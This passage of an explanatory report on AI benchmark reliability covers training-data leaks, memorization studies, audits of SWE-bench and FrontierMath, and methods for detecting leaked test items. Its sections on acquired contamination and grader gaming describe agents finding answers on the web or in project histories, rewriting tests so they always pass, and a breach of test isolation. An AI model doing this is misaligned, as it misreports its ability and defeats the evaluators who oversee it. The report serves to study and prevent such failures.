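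The probabilities that the models assigned to the correct solutions changed much earlier than the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with the loss, which falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. They used the clean models to estimate the lowest loss that a model could reach without contamination, even with unlimited computing. Almost every model trained with even a single copy had a lower loss than this. The estimate extrapolates from five small models, so the exact limit is uncertain, but a leak can clearly affect a model before it affects the score.

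Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though those copies made up a smaller share of their training text. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. In the 34-million-parameter models, extra fresh text made the correct solutions less probable only when the data contained about 32 copies or more, but in the 93-million-parameter models one copy was enough. The effect of a leak can therefore fade during a long training run, but it has less time to do so if the leak comes near the end.

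Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also improved the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but worsened it for models that had seen more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the heavily exposed models were learning to solve new problems while forgetting the memorized solutions, and that the forgetting had the larger effect. A model's test score can therefore fall after fine-tuning even though the model has become better at solving new problems.

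The length of the answer matters as well, because a model relying on memory must reproduce the whole solution without a slip. If the average loss per token is L, the chance of reproducing T tokens is

P = e^(−LT)

With L = 0.01, the chance is 37% for a 100-token solution and 2% for a 400-token one. In practice, a memorized solution often becomes easier to continue as it goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues modeled the loss at token t as E + A·t^(−α), where E is the loss that remains however large t gets and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the total loss stays bounded however long the solution is, so the model can recite even long solutions. Otherwise, the chance of success falls toward zero as solutions get longer.

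A higher temperature makes errors more likely. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Multiple-choice tests offer less of this protection because the model may need to memorize only the correct option.

#### Leaks that survive rewording

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the models' scores fell to nearly zero, no matter how many copies of the originals were in their training data. The models had memorized particular text instead of learning mathematics. But they were too small to solve competition problems, and perhaps too small to recognize a reworded one. Yang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, by contrast, was trained on reworded questions and could answer the originals.

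In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) tested larger models on 2,048 tasks that ability alone could not solve. Each task was a database query or a short Python program with one value missing, and the model chose among four values to fill it. The right choice depended on a private link between a made-up key and a value. The task did not reveal this link, so a model that had not seen it could only guess.

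For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. Singh trained one on the links for half the tasks and the other on the links for the rest, repeating each record 32 times. Each task therefore had one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that was not. This rules out the possibility that the leaked questions were easier.

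Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 3.2 points on database queries and 7.2 points on Python. It raised the larger Gemma 4 31B's accuracy by 10.7 points on database queries and 4.3 points on Python, so size alone does not determine the effect.

The gains also persisted when the tasks were changed, at 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording and 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh renamed the database tables or data fields. They persisted because every version kept the same key and the same right answer, which was all the model had to remember. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a reworded problem no longer matched the memorized text.

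LeakScale shows convincingly that exposure can cause a score to rise, but its figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. They depend on the number of repetitions, how strongly Singh applied the adapters, and the temperature, which was 1.8 in one of the four combinations and 0.7 in the others. On an ordinary benchmark, a capable model would also answer many questions correctly without a leak, so a leak could raise its score less.

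### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium disclosed that it had accidentally trained its open model, Soofi S, on rephrased questions from GPQA, including the Diamond subset. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that outsiders had found the questions in the consortium's published training data. The developers confirmed this in a revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

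Benchmarks often have a training part, which developers may train on, and a test part, which they should not. The consortium had built a dataset of English and German paraphrases of questions from the training parts of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training part, but the site that hosts it labels its only file "train" by default. The consortium's software selected files by that label, so it mistakenly paraphrased GPQA's test questions and translated them into German.

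The dataset entered the last main phase of training, when developers concentrate on their best data. During this phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 questions. The rise did not look suspicious because it was gradual and the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU over the same period.

Nobody knows how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak, because the consortium did not train a second model without the leaked questions. The whole paraphrased dataset made up only about 0.05% of the data for this phase, but GPQA is small, so that share of several trillion tokens can still contain many versions of each question. The leak also came late, and the consortium tested the model at the end of the phase, which left little further training that could dilute the effect.

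Droste and colleagues then checked the rest of the dataset and found the same error for three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model. They withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison and released a corrected dataset. They now check each benchmark's files against a list based on its original publication, which should prevent this particular mistake. They also plan to screen training data for runs of words that match test questions, but such filters usually miss paraphrases.

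Outsiders found this leak only because the consortium had published its training data. A developer that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without anyone noticing, so the disclosure is not evidence that Soofi S is more contaminated than closed models.

### What a held-out test set prevents

Keeping GPQA private would have prevented the Soofi S leak. But Angulo and colleagues claim that a held-out test set prevents only direct leaks. This is partly true by definition, because they class a training leak as direct if holding out the test would have prevented it. The claim is still a useful warning, because a hospital that writes a private test from published case reports may believe that no model has been trained on the material, even though all the reports were in the models' training data.

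For acquired contamination, the claim is too strong. A model cannot find a test's questions and answers on the web if nobody has posted them there, so keeping the test private does prevent this for as long as it stays private. The model could still find the source material or an answer left in the test environment. Privacy is also less secure when evaluators send questions to a developer's own servers, since the developer may be able to record them.

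Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on some of a benchmark's questions raises scores on the others. They split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the questions or rewritten versions that required the same solution. They tested it on the original questions from both halves. MuSR contains reasoning puzzles told as stories, and MBPP contains short Python exercises. The final column shows scores on a related benchmark before and after training on the rewritten versions.

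| Benchmark | Score before | After exact copies (seen / unseen half) | After rewritten versions (seen / unseen half) | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the table shows the rewritten version that gave the highest score on the seen half. On MuSR, the model gained about 21 points on unseen puzzles, as much as on the seen ones, so holding out half of the test would not have revealed the contamination. On ZebraLogic, training on rewritten versions barely raised the score, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost nine points.

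Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result shallow generalization, meaning that the model improved at one kind of test question without improving on related tasks. There is strong evidence that the model improved, but weaker evidence that the improvement was shallow. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only slightly above guessing, so a real gain might not have shown up in the score. For ZebraLogic, the comparison was a science test, which is not closely related to logic puzzles. The gain on MBPP carried over to HumanEval, so the model may have become better at programming.

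The team also tried to measure the effect with a realistic share of matching examples in the training data. They had searched Olmo 3's training data and found equivalents of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Many of these were probably written independently, since MBPP includes standard exercises such as flattening a nested list. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples match any given test question.

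They then fine-tuned three models for ten passes on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. These models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the score of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

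This amount is realistic for common programming exercises, but it may not be for MuSR, since the team had found no equivalents of its puzzles in Olmo 3's data. The team also rewrote all 125 puzzles at once, so MuSR-like material made up 5% of the examples. The experiment shows that a modest number of rewritten questions can raise scores on unseen ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training data raise MuSR scores by ten points.

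Overall, the results support Angulo and colleagues' warning as it applies to benchmarks that publish some questions and hold out others of the same kind. A fully private test with an unfamiliar format protects better because developers have no examples to imitate.

### Answers found during a test

An agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers even if it has never trained on them. Angulo and colleagues credit Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI with describing this as search-time contamination in 2025. It can affect even a benchmark released after the model's training data ended, because the agent searches the live web.

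The leak can happen gradually. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels, which can all occur during one attempt:

1. The search results include addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier.
2. The agent encounters the context of the question.
3. The agent finds the answer itself, so that the task becomes copying.

Even the benchmark's name can help an agent find the answers, because the agent can search for it. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting off web access, but then they can't test how well an agent does research online. For those tests, they have to block pages that contain the benchmark and check which pages the agent visited. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model obeys.

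Answers can also be inside the test environment. In a software repair task, the agent receives a copy of a project as it was before someone fixed a bug. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can look up the fix. Solutions have also turned up in configuration files and in leftovers from earlier work. Research that Angulo and colleagues cite found that removing the later history lowers agents' scores, so some agents had benefited from it. Cleaning the environment does not help with direct contamination, where a model memorized the fix in training.

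Acquired contamination belongs to a particular test run, not to the benchmark, because it can depend on whether the evaluator allows web access and whether the model looks for the answer. A benchmark's developers therefore cannot guarantee that later scores will be free of it. Most known cases involve agents, but this may exaggerate the difference between agents and other models, because agents leave transcripts where people can see them finding the answer.

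#### Grader gaming

An agent can also pass without knowing the answer by exploiting the scoring program. For example, if a task asks it to repair some code and the scoring program runs a set of tests, the agent could change the tests so that they always pass. This differs from finding the official fix in the project's history, which gives the agent the answer.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, separated these two problems in its 2025 account of cheating by agents. Angulo and colleagues do the same, and leave grader gaming out of their five types because it gives the model no information about the answer. The two problems need different remedies. Deleting the project's history would not protect the tests from tampering, and running the tests from a protected copy would not stop the agent from looking up the fix. Neither label implies anything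 about the model's intentions.

Both problems can arise in the same run. In July 2026, isolation was breached during a test run of a cybersecurity benchmark, and accounts differ on whether the breach exposed the answers or targeted the scoring program.

### What evaluators disclose

Since a leak can depend on a single run, readers need to know how each published score was produced. Angulo and colleagues examined what evaluators report in 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluation reports. Two people who had not helped design the study read each document. They took the first capability score in the text and judged whether the document reported each of eight details about it fully, partly or not at all. Three documents proved unsuitable, leaving 38.

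| Information about the score | Fully reported | Fully or partly reported | Readers agreed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups of questions | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
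| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |
| Whether others can generate new questions | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 |

No document addressed all five types of contamination. The 5% for acquired contamination represents one of the 21 documents in which the model could obtain answers during the test. System cards disclosed the least, perhaps because they cover dozens of evaluations in limited space.

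Angulo and colleagues found that 13% of documents fully reported elicitation, which meant identifying the testing software and giving at least two of four details: the software's version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. They summarize this figure as the share of documents that report their budgets, but a document could state its computing budget and still fall short of the standard. Almost all the documents gave some information about elicitation, but few gave enough to repeat the test.

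The two readers often disagreed. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The study used a weighted version, in which confusing "fully" with "not at all" counts as a larger disagreement than confusing "fully" with "partly". The median kappa was 0.21. When one reader judged five documents a second time, the two sets of judgments had a kappa of 0.84, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

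Kappa is zero for derivative and distributional contamination even though the readers agreed on 79% of documents. Both readers marked nearly every document as reporting nothing, so chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The readers had real disagreements about subgroup results and acquired contamination. Ten of the 18 remaining disputes about acquired contamination were about whether the model had any way to obtain answers during the test.

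One author settled the 98 of 280 judgments that were disputed, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The finding that few documents report fully on contamination is more certain, because the readers mostly agreed when a document contained no information. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score, on which an evaluator can mark a type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. For a closed model, evaluators will often have to mark "unknown" for training data, but they can check their own transcripts.

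## Faulty questions and faulty grading

Leaked answers and lucky selection raise scores, but faults in a benchmark's questions or scoring program can raise or lower them, even for a model that has never seen the test.

### How faults raise and lower scores

When an answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer and gains them for giving the same wrong answer as the key. An underspecified task leaves out something the solver needs to know, so a reasonable solution can fail.

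Instructions can also contradict the scoring. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. One task told the agent to use a particular data file, but the reference solution read a different one. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring program searched for drug names such as Foscarnet. Several rounds of human review missed both faults, and the benchmark's creators later confirmed them.

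Over-strict grading rejects correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the physics test PHYBench, in which a model had to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the stored answer of √6P/18, but the scoring program gave it zero.

Weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. One task in *SWE-bench Pro*, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer software tasks, requires the agent to let people register with an invitation but no email address. According to the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the tests supplied an email address every time, so they never checked the requested change.

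Even a solution that deserves to pass may not be good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the tests. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so this result does not measure the best they could do.

When a benchmark has both strict and weak tests, their combined effect depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the tasks, and the tests reject correct solutions at rate r and accept wrong ones at rate a. Its expected score is

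score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports estimates that SWE-bench Pro rejects 24% of correct solutions (r) and accepts 8.5% of wrong ones (a). At these rates, a model that solves 90% of the tasks would score 69%, and one that solves 10% would score 15%. Scores are too high for models that solve fewer than about 26% of the tasks and too low for the rest. The gap between any two models shrinks by about a third, but their order stays the same if the error rates are the same for both. The estimates are rough because they come from an AI judge's verdicts on 30 tasks. Datacurve, which produced them, also has a competing benchmark.

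### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real repairs to open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. Some tests check the repair and others check that the rest of the program still works, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

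Many faults remained. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the task did not specify. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
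- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the task did not mention. The original repair for one task had fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, which would have left room for only 13 or 14 more tasks. That limit could explain why progress had slowed in the previous six months, when the top score rose by just six points.

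The 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. It already exceeds the earlier error rate estimate of 5–10% on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find weak tests, because these let incorrect solutions pass. Research cited in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

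### How impossible tasks reveal memorization

A task that nobody could pass from its description alone can help detect contamination. If the tests require a function name that the task never mentions, a model that passes has either guessed the name or learned it elsewhere. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit.

The ceiling of 83.6% is therefore not a real limit. If all 31 tasks were among the 82 faulty ones, a model that scored 80.9% and passed the same 31 would have solved about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. Its score would understate its performance on sound tasks, even though the score includes passes on faulty ones.

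How strongly the 31 passes suggest a leak depends on what "almost impossible" means. If a model with no leaked knowledge had a 10% chance of passing each of the 82 tasks, it would pass about eight, and 31 would be extremely unlikely. With a 30% chance, it would pass about 25, and 31 would not be very surprising. The passes are more convincing evidence when the model's reasoning shows where the answer came from. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the project it was repairing. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, so it could have passed without seeing the benchmark.

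#### Probing models for memorized fixes

OpenAI then looked for memorized answers directly. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, official fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

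All three models could reproduce details of at least some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task identifier and part of the description, about avoiding a database query when a username is missing. It produced the official fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment from the official change word for word.
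- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier. It gave the old and new patterns for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

This is strong evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the probe cannot show how much memory raised their scores. A model might recall a fix after 15 turns of targeted questions and still not use it in an ordinary test. The probe could also miss material that a model cannot recite but that still helps it solve a task.

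Another way to estimate the effect is to remove tasks that models seem to have memorized and see whether the results change. Notes titled *SWE-bench* describe how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic removed a task from every model's score if any model in the comparison seemed to have memorized it. At the main threshold, this filter removed 8–15% of the tasks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Most of the lead therefore did not depend on memorization that the filter could detect.

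### SWE-bench Pro and the missing ten points

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorization. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, audited 100 random Pro tasks with the help of Claude. Its main complaints were weak tests and long lists of requirements that the tests did not check. In one task, a correct solution would fail because the tests preserved a mistake from the original project, which had made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of".

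OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks, on which the top pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running code and tests, and a researcher made the final judgment, counting 200 as broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

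If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so the top score of 80.3% must include at least 10.3 points, or about 75 passes, from broken tasks. This minimum assumes the model passed every sound task. If it passed 90% of them, 17.3 points came from broken ones.

Weak tests are one explanation, since OpenAI counted a task as broken if incomplete solutions could pass. They probably can't explain all of it. The table subtracts every task whose main fault was weak tests, treating the model as having passed all of them.

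| Review | Broken tasks | Minimum contribution to the 80.3% | Tasks with mainly weak tests | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 7.7 points | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| Software engineers | 34.1% | 14.4 points | 9.4% | 5.0 points |

The remaining points must come from tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. Some of these tasks may also have had weak tests, because the engineers often found several faults in one task. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, which would mean the "broken" tasks were unfair but not impossible.

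Leaked answers are another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 mentioned evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot use its audit to tell these explanations apart.

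The top score also casts doubt on Datacurve's estimate that the tests reject 24% of correct solutions. At that rate, even a perfect model would score only about 76%. Either the true rate is lower, or the best models' solutions meet requirements that the tasks leave out.

### Errors in FrontierMath

SWE-bench takes its tests from software projects, whose programmers wrote them for another purpose. Problems written for a benchmark can be faulty too. Mathematicians wrote and checked original problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and many of the problems would take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked them.

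Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version of the benchmark, released on June 12. The original had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in the harder Tier 4. Epoch AI addressed errors in 147 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

Earlier human reviews had suggested that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The difference between that figure and the 42% error rate may depend partly on what counts as an error. The website systems-analysis.ru describes an earlier second review of 35 problems, which found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two answers that were too easy to guess. Wrong answers alone give an error rate of 6%. If the ten faults were in ten different problems, counting them all gives 29%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 44%, which just includes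 42%.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking remained broadly similar. This would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score by a similar amount. The old scores were therefore fairly reliable for comparing models but understated how much mathematics the models could do.

Twelve of the benchmark's problems are public. The rest are private, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, can see a subset of them, and this access became part of a dispute over o3's score. Keeping problems private helps prevent leaks, but it also means fewer people can notice errors. Outsiders were able to inspect SWE-bench Pro's tasks, and they found its faults months before OpenAI's audit.

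### How reliable AI auditors are

AI models have made large audits much cheaper. Tu and colleagues checked 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models for less than $15. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

The reliability of such figures depends on precision, the share of reported faults that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that the auditor finds. When people reviewed 56 of the reported major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, about 19% of tasks would have a confirmed major fault, not counting faults the auditor missed. Wang and colleagues' method found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line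 work, had repaired independently.

Audits also find more faults when the auditor can see records of agents attempting the tasks. In Wang and colleagues' study, audits with only the task materials found, on average, 53% of the major faults found by audits with these records. Using several models helps as well. The five models in Tu and colleagues' audit together identified 83.3% of the 24 faults that experts had found, while Wang and colleagues report 54.2% for the best single model from that audit on the same tasks.

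OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Pro tasks twice, once with engineers and once with AI agents, and the two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. The engineers judged more tasks to be broken and chose weak tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did. The reviews were not fully independent, because both covered only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and the engineers could consult the AI analysis after forming their own first judgment. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same way, so they may contain undetected faults.

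AI auditors are less dependable on some kinds of questions than on others, and they can introduce new flaws when they revise questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports results from BenchMarker, a tool that uses language models to find badly written multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.66 on AI benchmarks but 0.39 on educational tests. When three models revised questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the tool found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions. Human review is therefore especially important when an audit changes a benchmark rather than only flagging faults.

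### Auditing only the failures

Looking for faulty questions only among those a model failed is efficient, but it can favor that model. Suppose models A and B both score 70 on a 100-question test. Ten questions are so badly written that passing them is luck, and each model passed a different five. If A's developer audits only A's failures, it removes the five faulty questions that A failed and B passed. A then scores 70 out of 95, or 74%, and B scores 65 out of 95, or 68%. The audit gives A a lead of more than five points, even though every question it removed was faulty.

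Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to review six benchmarks, but for four of them the physicists audited only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. After the audit removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. These scores correspond to about 95 and 91 correct answers, so the rise came almost entirely from the smaller number of questions. Claude Fable 5's correct answers fell from about 95 to 88. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0, although chance could easily explain a difference that small on 116 questions.

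After Ansari and colleagues corrected PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last of three models to first, scoring 90.2% against 89.9% and 87.6%. These scores are too close to establish an order, and they had also replaced the scoring program. Their corrections to CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, provide better evidence. They kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 and used the same scoring method before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, the other two models gained at least 27 points each, and the order stayed the same. The original scores had therefore greatly understated what all three models could do.

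*From Small to Large* (2026) shows how an audit can check for bias towards failures. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those all twelve had solved. The auditor did not know which group a question belonged to or how any model had answered. A second AI then tried to defend each answer key the auditor had questioned, and 125 objections survived.

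At least 59 of the 107 questions that every model missed were faulty by this standard, compared with at most six of the 60 that every model solved. An audit of only the missed questions could therefore have overlooked some faults. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Because the auditor was also a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the models being tested and wrongly reject a key. Having a second model argue for the key reduces this risk, but human experts would provide a more independent check.

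### Ganhotra's proposal for audit trails

Readers can judge an audit only if they know which tasks the auditors examined and what they decided about each one. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with the following information:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks do not state
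- what the organizers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The second score would be particularly useful for SWE-bench Pro. With OpenAI's verdict on each task, anyone could calculate how much of the 80.3% came from sound tasks and compare models on those alone. Wang and colleagues released their findings for every task, so this kind of disclosure is practical. To guard against an audit that favors one model, the audit trail should also record how the auditors chose tasks and whether they examined passes as well as failures.

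Publishing unstated requirements could let developers train their models to meet them. Repairing the tasks first would avoid this. For a private benchmark, the organizer could publish both scores and the number and types of faults without revealing the questions.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose the test's contents or how it had checked the tasks. An audit trail would make such a score easier to interpret, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's account unless an independent reviewer could see the tasks.

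## Detecting leaked test items from text and model probabilities

Methods for detecting leaked test questions differ mainly in the access they need. Developers can search their own training data. Outsiders usually must look for signs of a leak in the probabilities a model assigns to text, or in its answers alone. Benchmark creators can make detection easier by marking their questions before publication.

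### Searching the training data

The standard search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both a test question and the training data. For a question of m words, the overlap is

overlap = (number of the question's n-grams found in the training data) / (m − n + 1)

Developers count a question as leaked if its overlap with the training data passes a threshold, and their thresholds vary widely. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Llama Series Models* (Li, 2023), GPT-3's developers flagged a question if one 13-gram matched. PaLM's developers flagged it if at least 70% of its 8-grams matched, and GPT-4's developers looked for a matching run of at least 50 characters.

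Small edits can keep these rules from detecting a copied question. A 20-word question contains eight 13-grams and thirteen 8-grams. If a copy changes only the tenth word, all eight 13-grams stop matching, because each includes that word. Eight of the thirteen 8-grams also stop matching, which leaves an overlap of 38%. Neither GPT-3's rule nor PaLM's would flag the copy, although it still reveals the answer. Translating the question removes almost every match.

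A looser rule catches more edited copies but also flags more text that never leaked. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) studied the Pile, a large public collection of training text with a separate test portion. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in the test portion's Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training portion, as did 76.9% of those in its GitHub code.

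A match may also cover only harmless parts of a question. GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. Many of these matches may show only that the training data contained the passage, not the question or answer.

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) describes LLM Decontaminator, a tool that uses a language model to find reworded benchmark questions in training data. Like n-gram search, it requires access to that data.

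### Min-K% Prob and other membership tests

Membership inference means judging from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method treats a low loss on the text as a sign that the model trained on it. But a model also assigns a low loss to new text made up of ordinary phrases.

Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks only at the tokens the model found least likely. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising tokens, while training on a text makes them less surprising. As Duan and colleagues define it, the score is

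Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where E is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and the sum runs over the tokens xᵢ in E. Suppose a question has ten tokens and k is 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, the score is (3.00 + 3.91)/2 ≈ 3.5. If another model gives them 0.30 and 0.20, its score is about 1.4, which makes it more likely that this model trained on the question. The auditor still has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on how predictable the text was to begin with.

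Researchers usually measure methods for detecting training texts by the AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a more suspicious score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on models trained on the Pile, using texts from its training and test portions. Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of 0.521 on a model with 12 billion parameters, and the best method reached 0.558. No method exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub.

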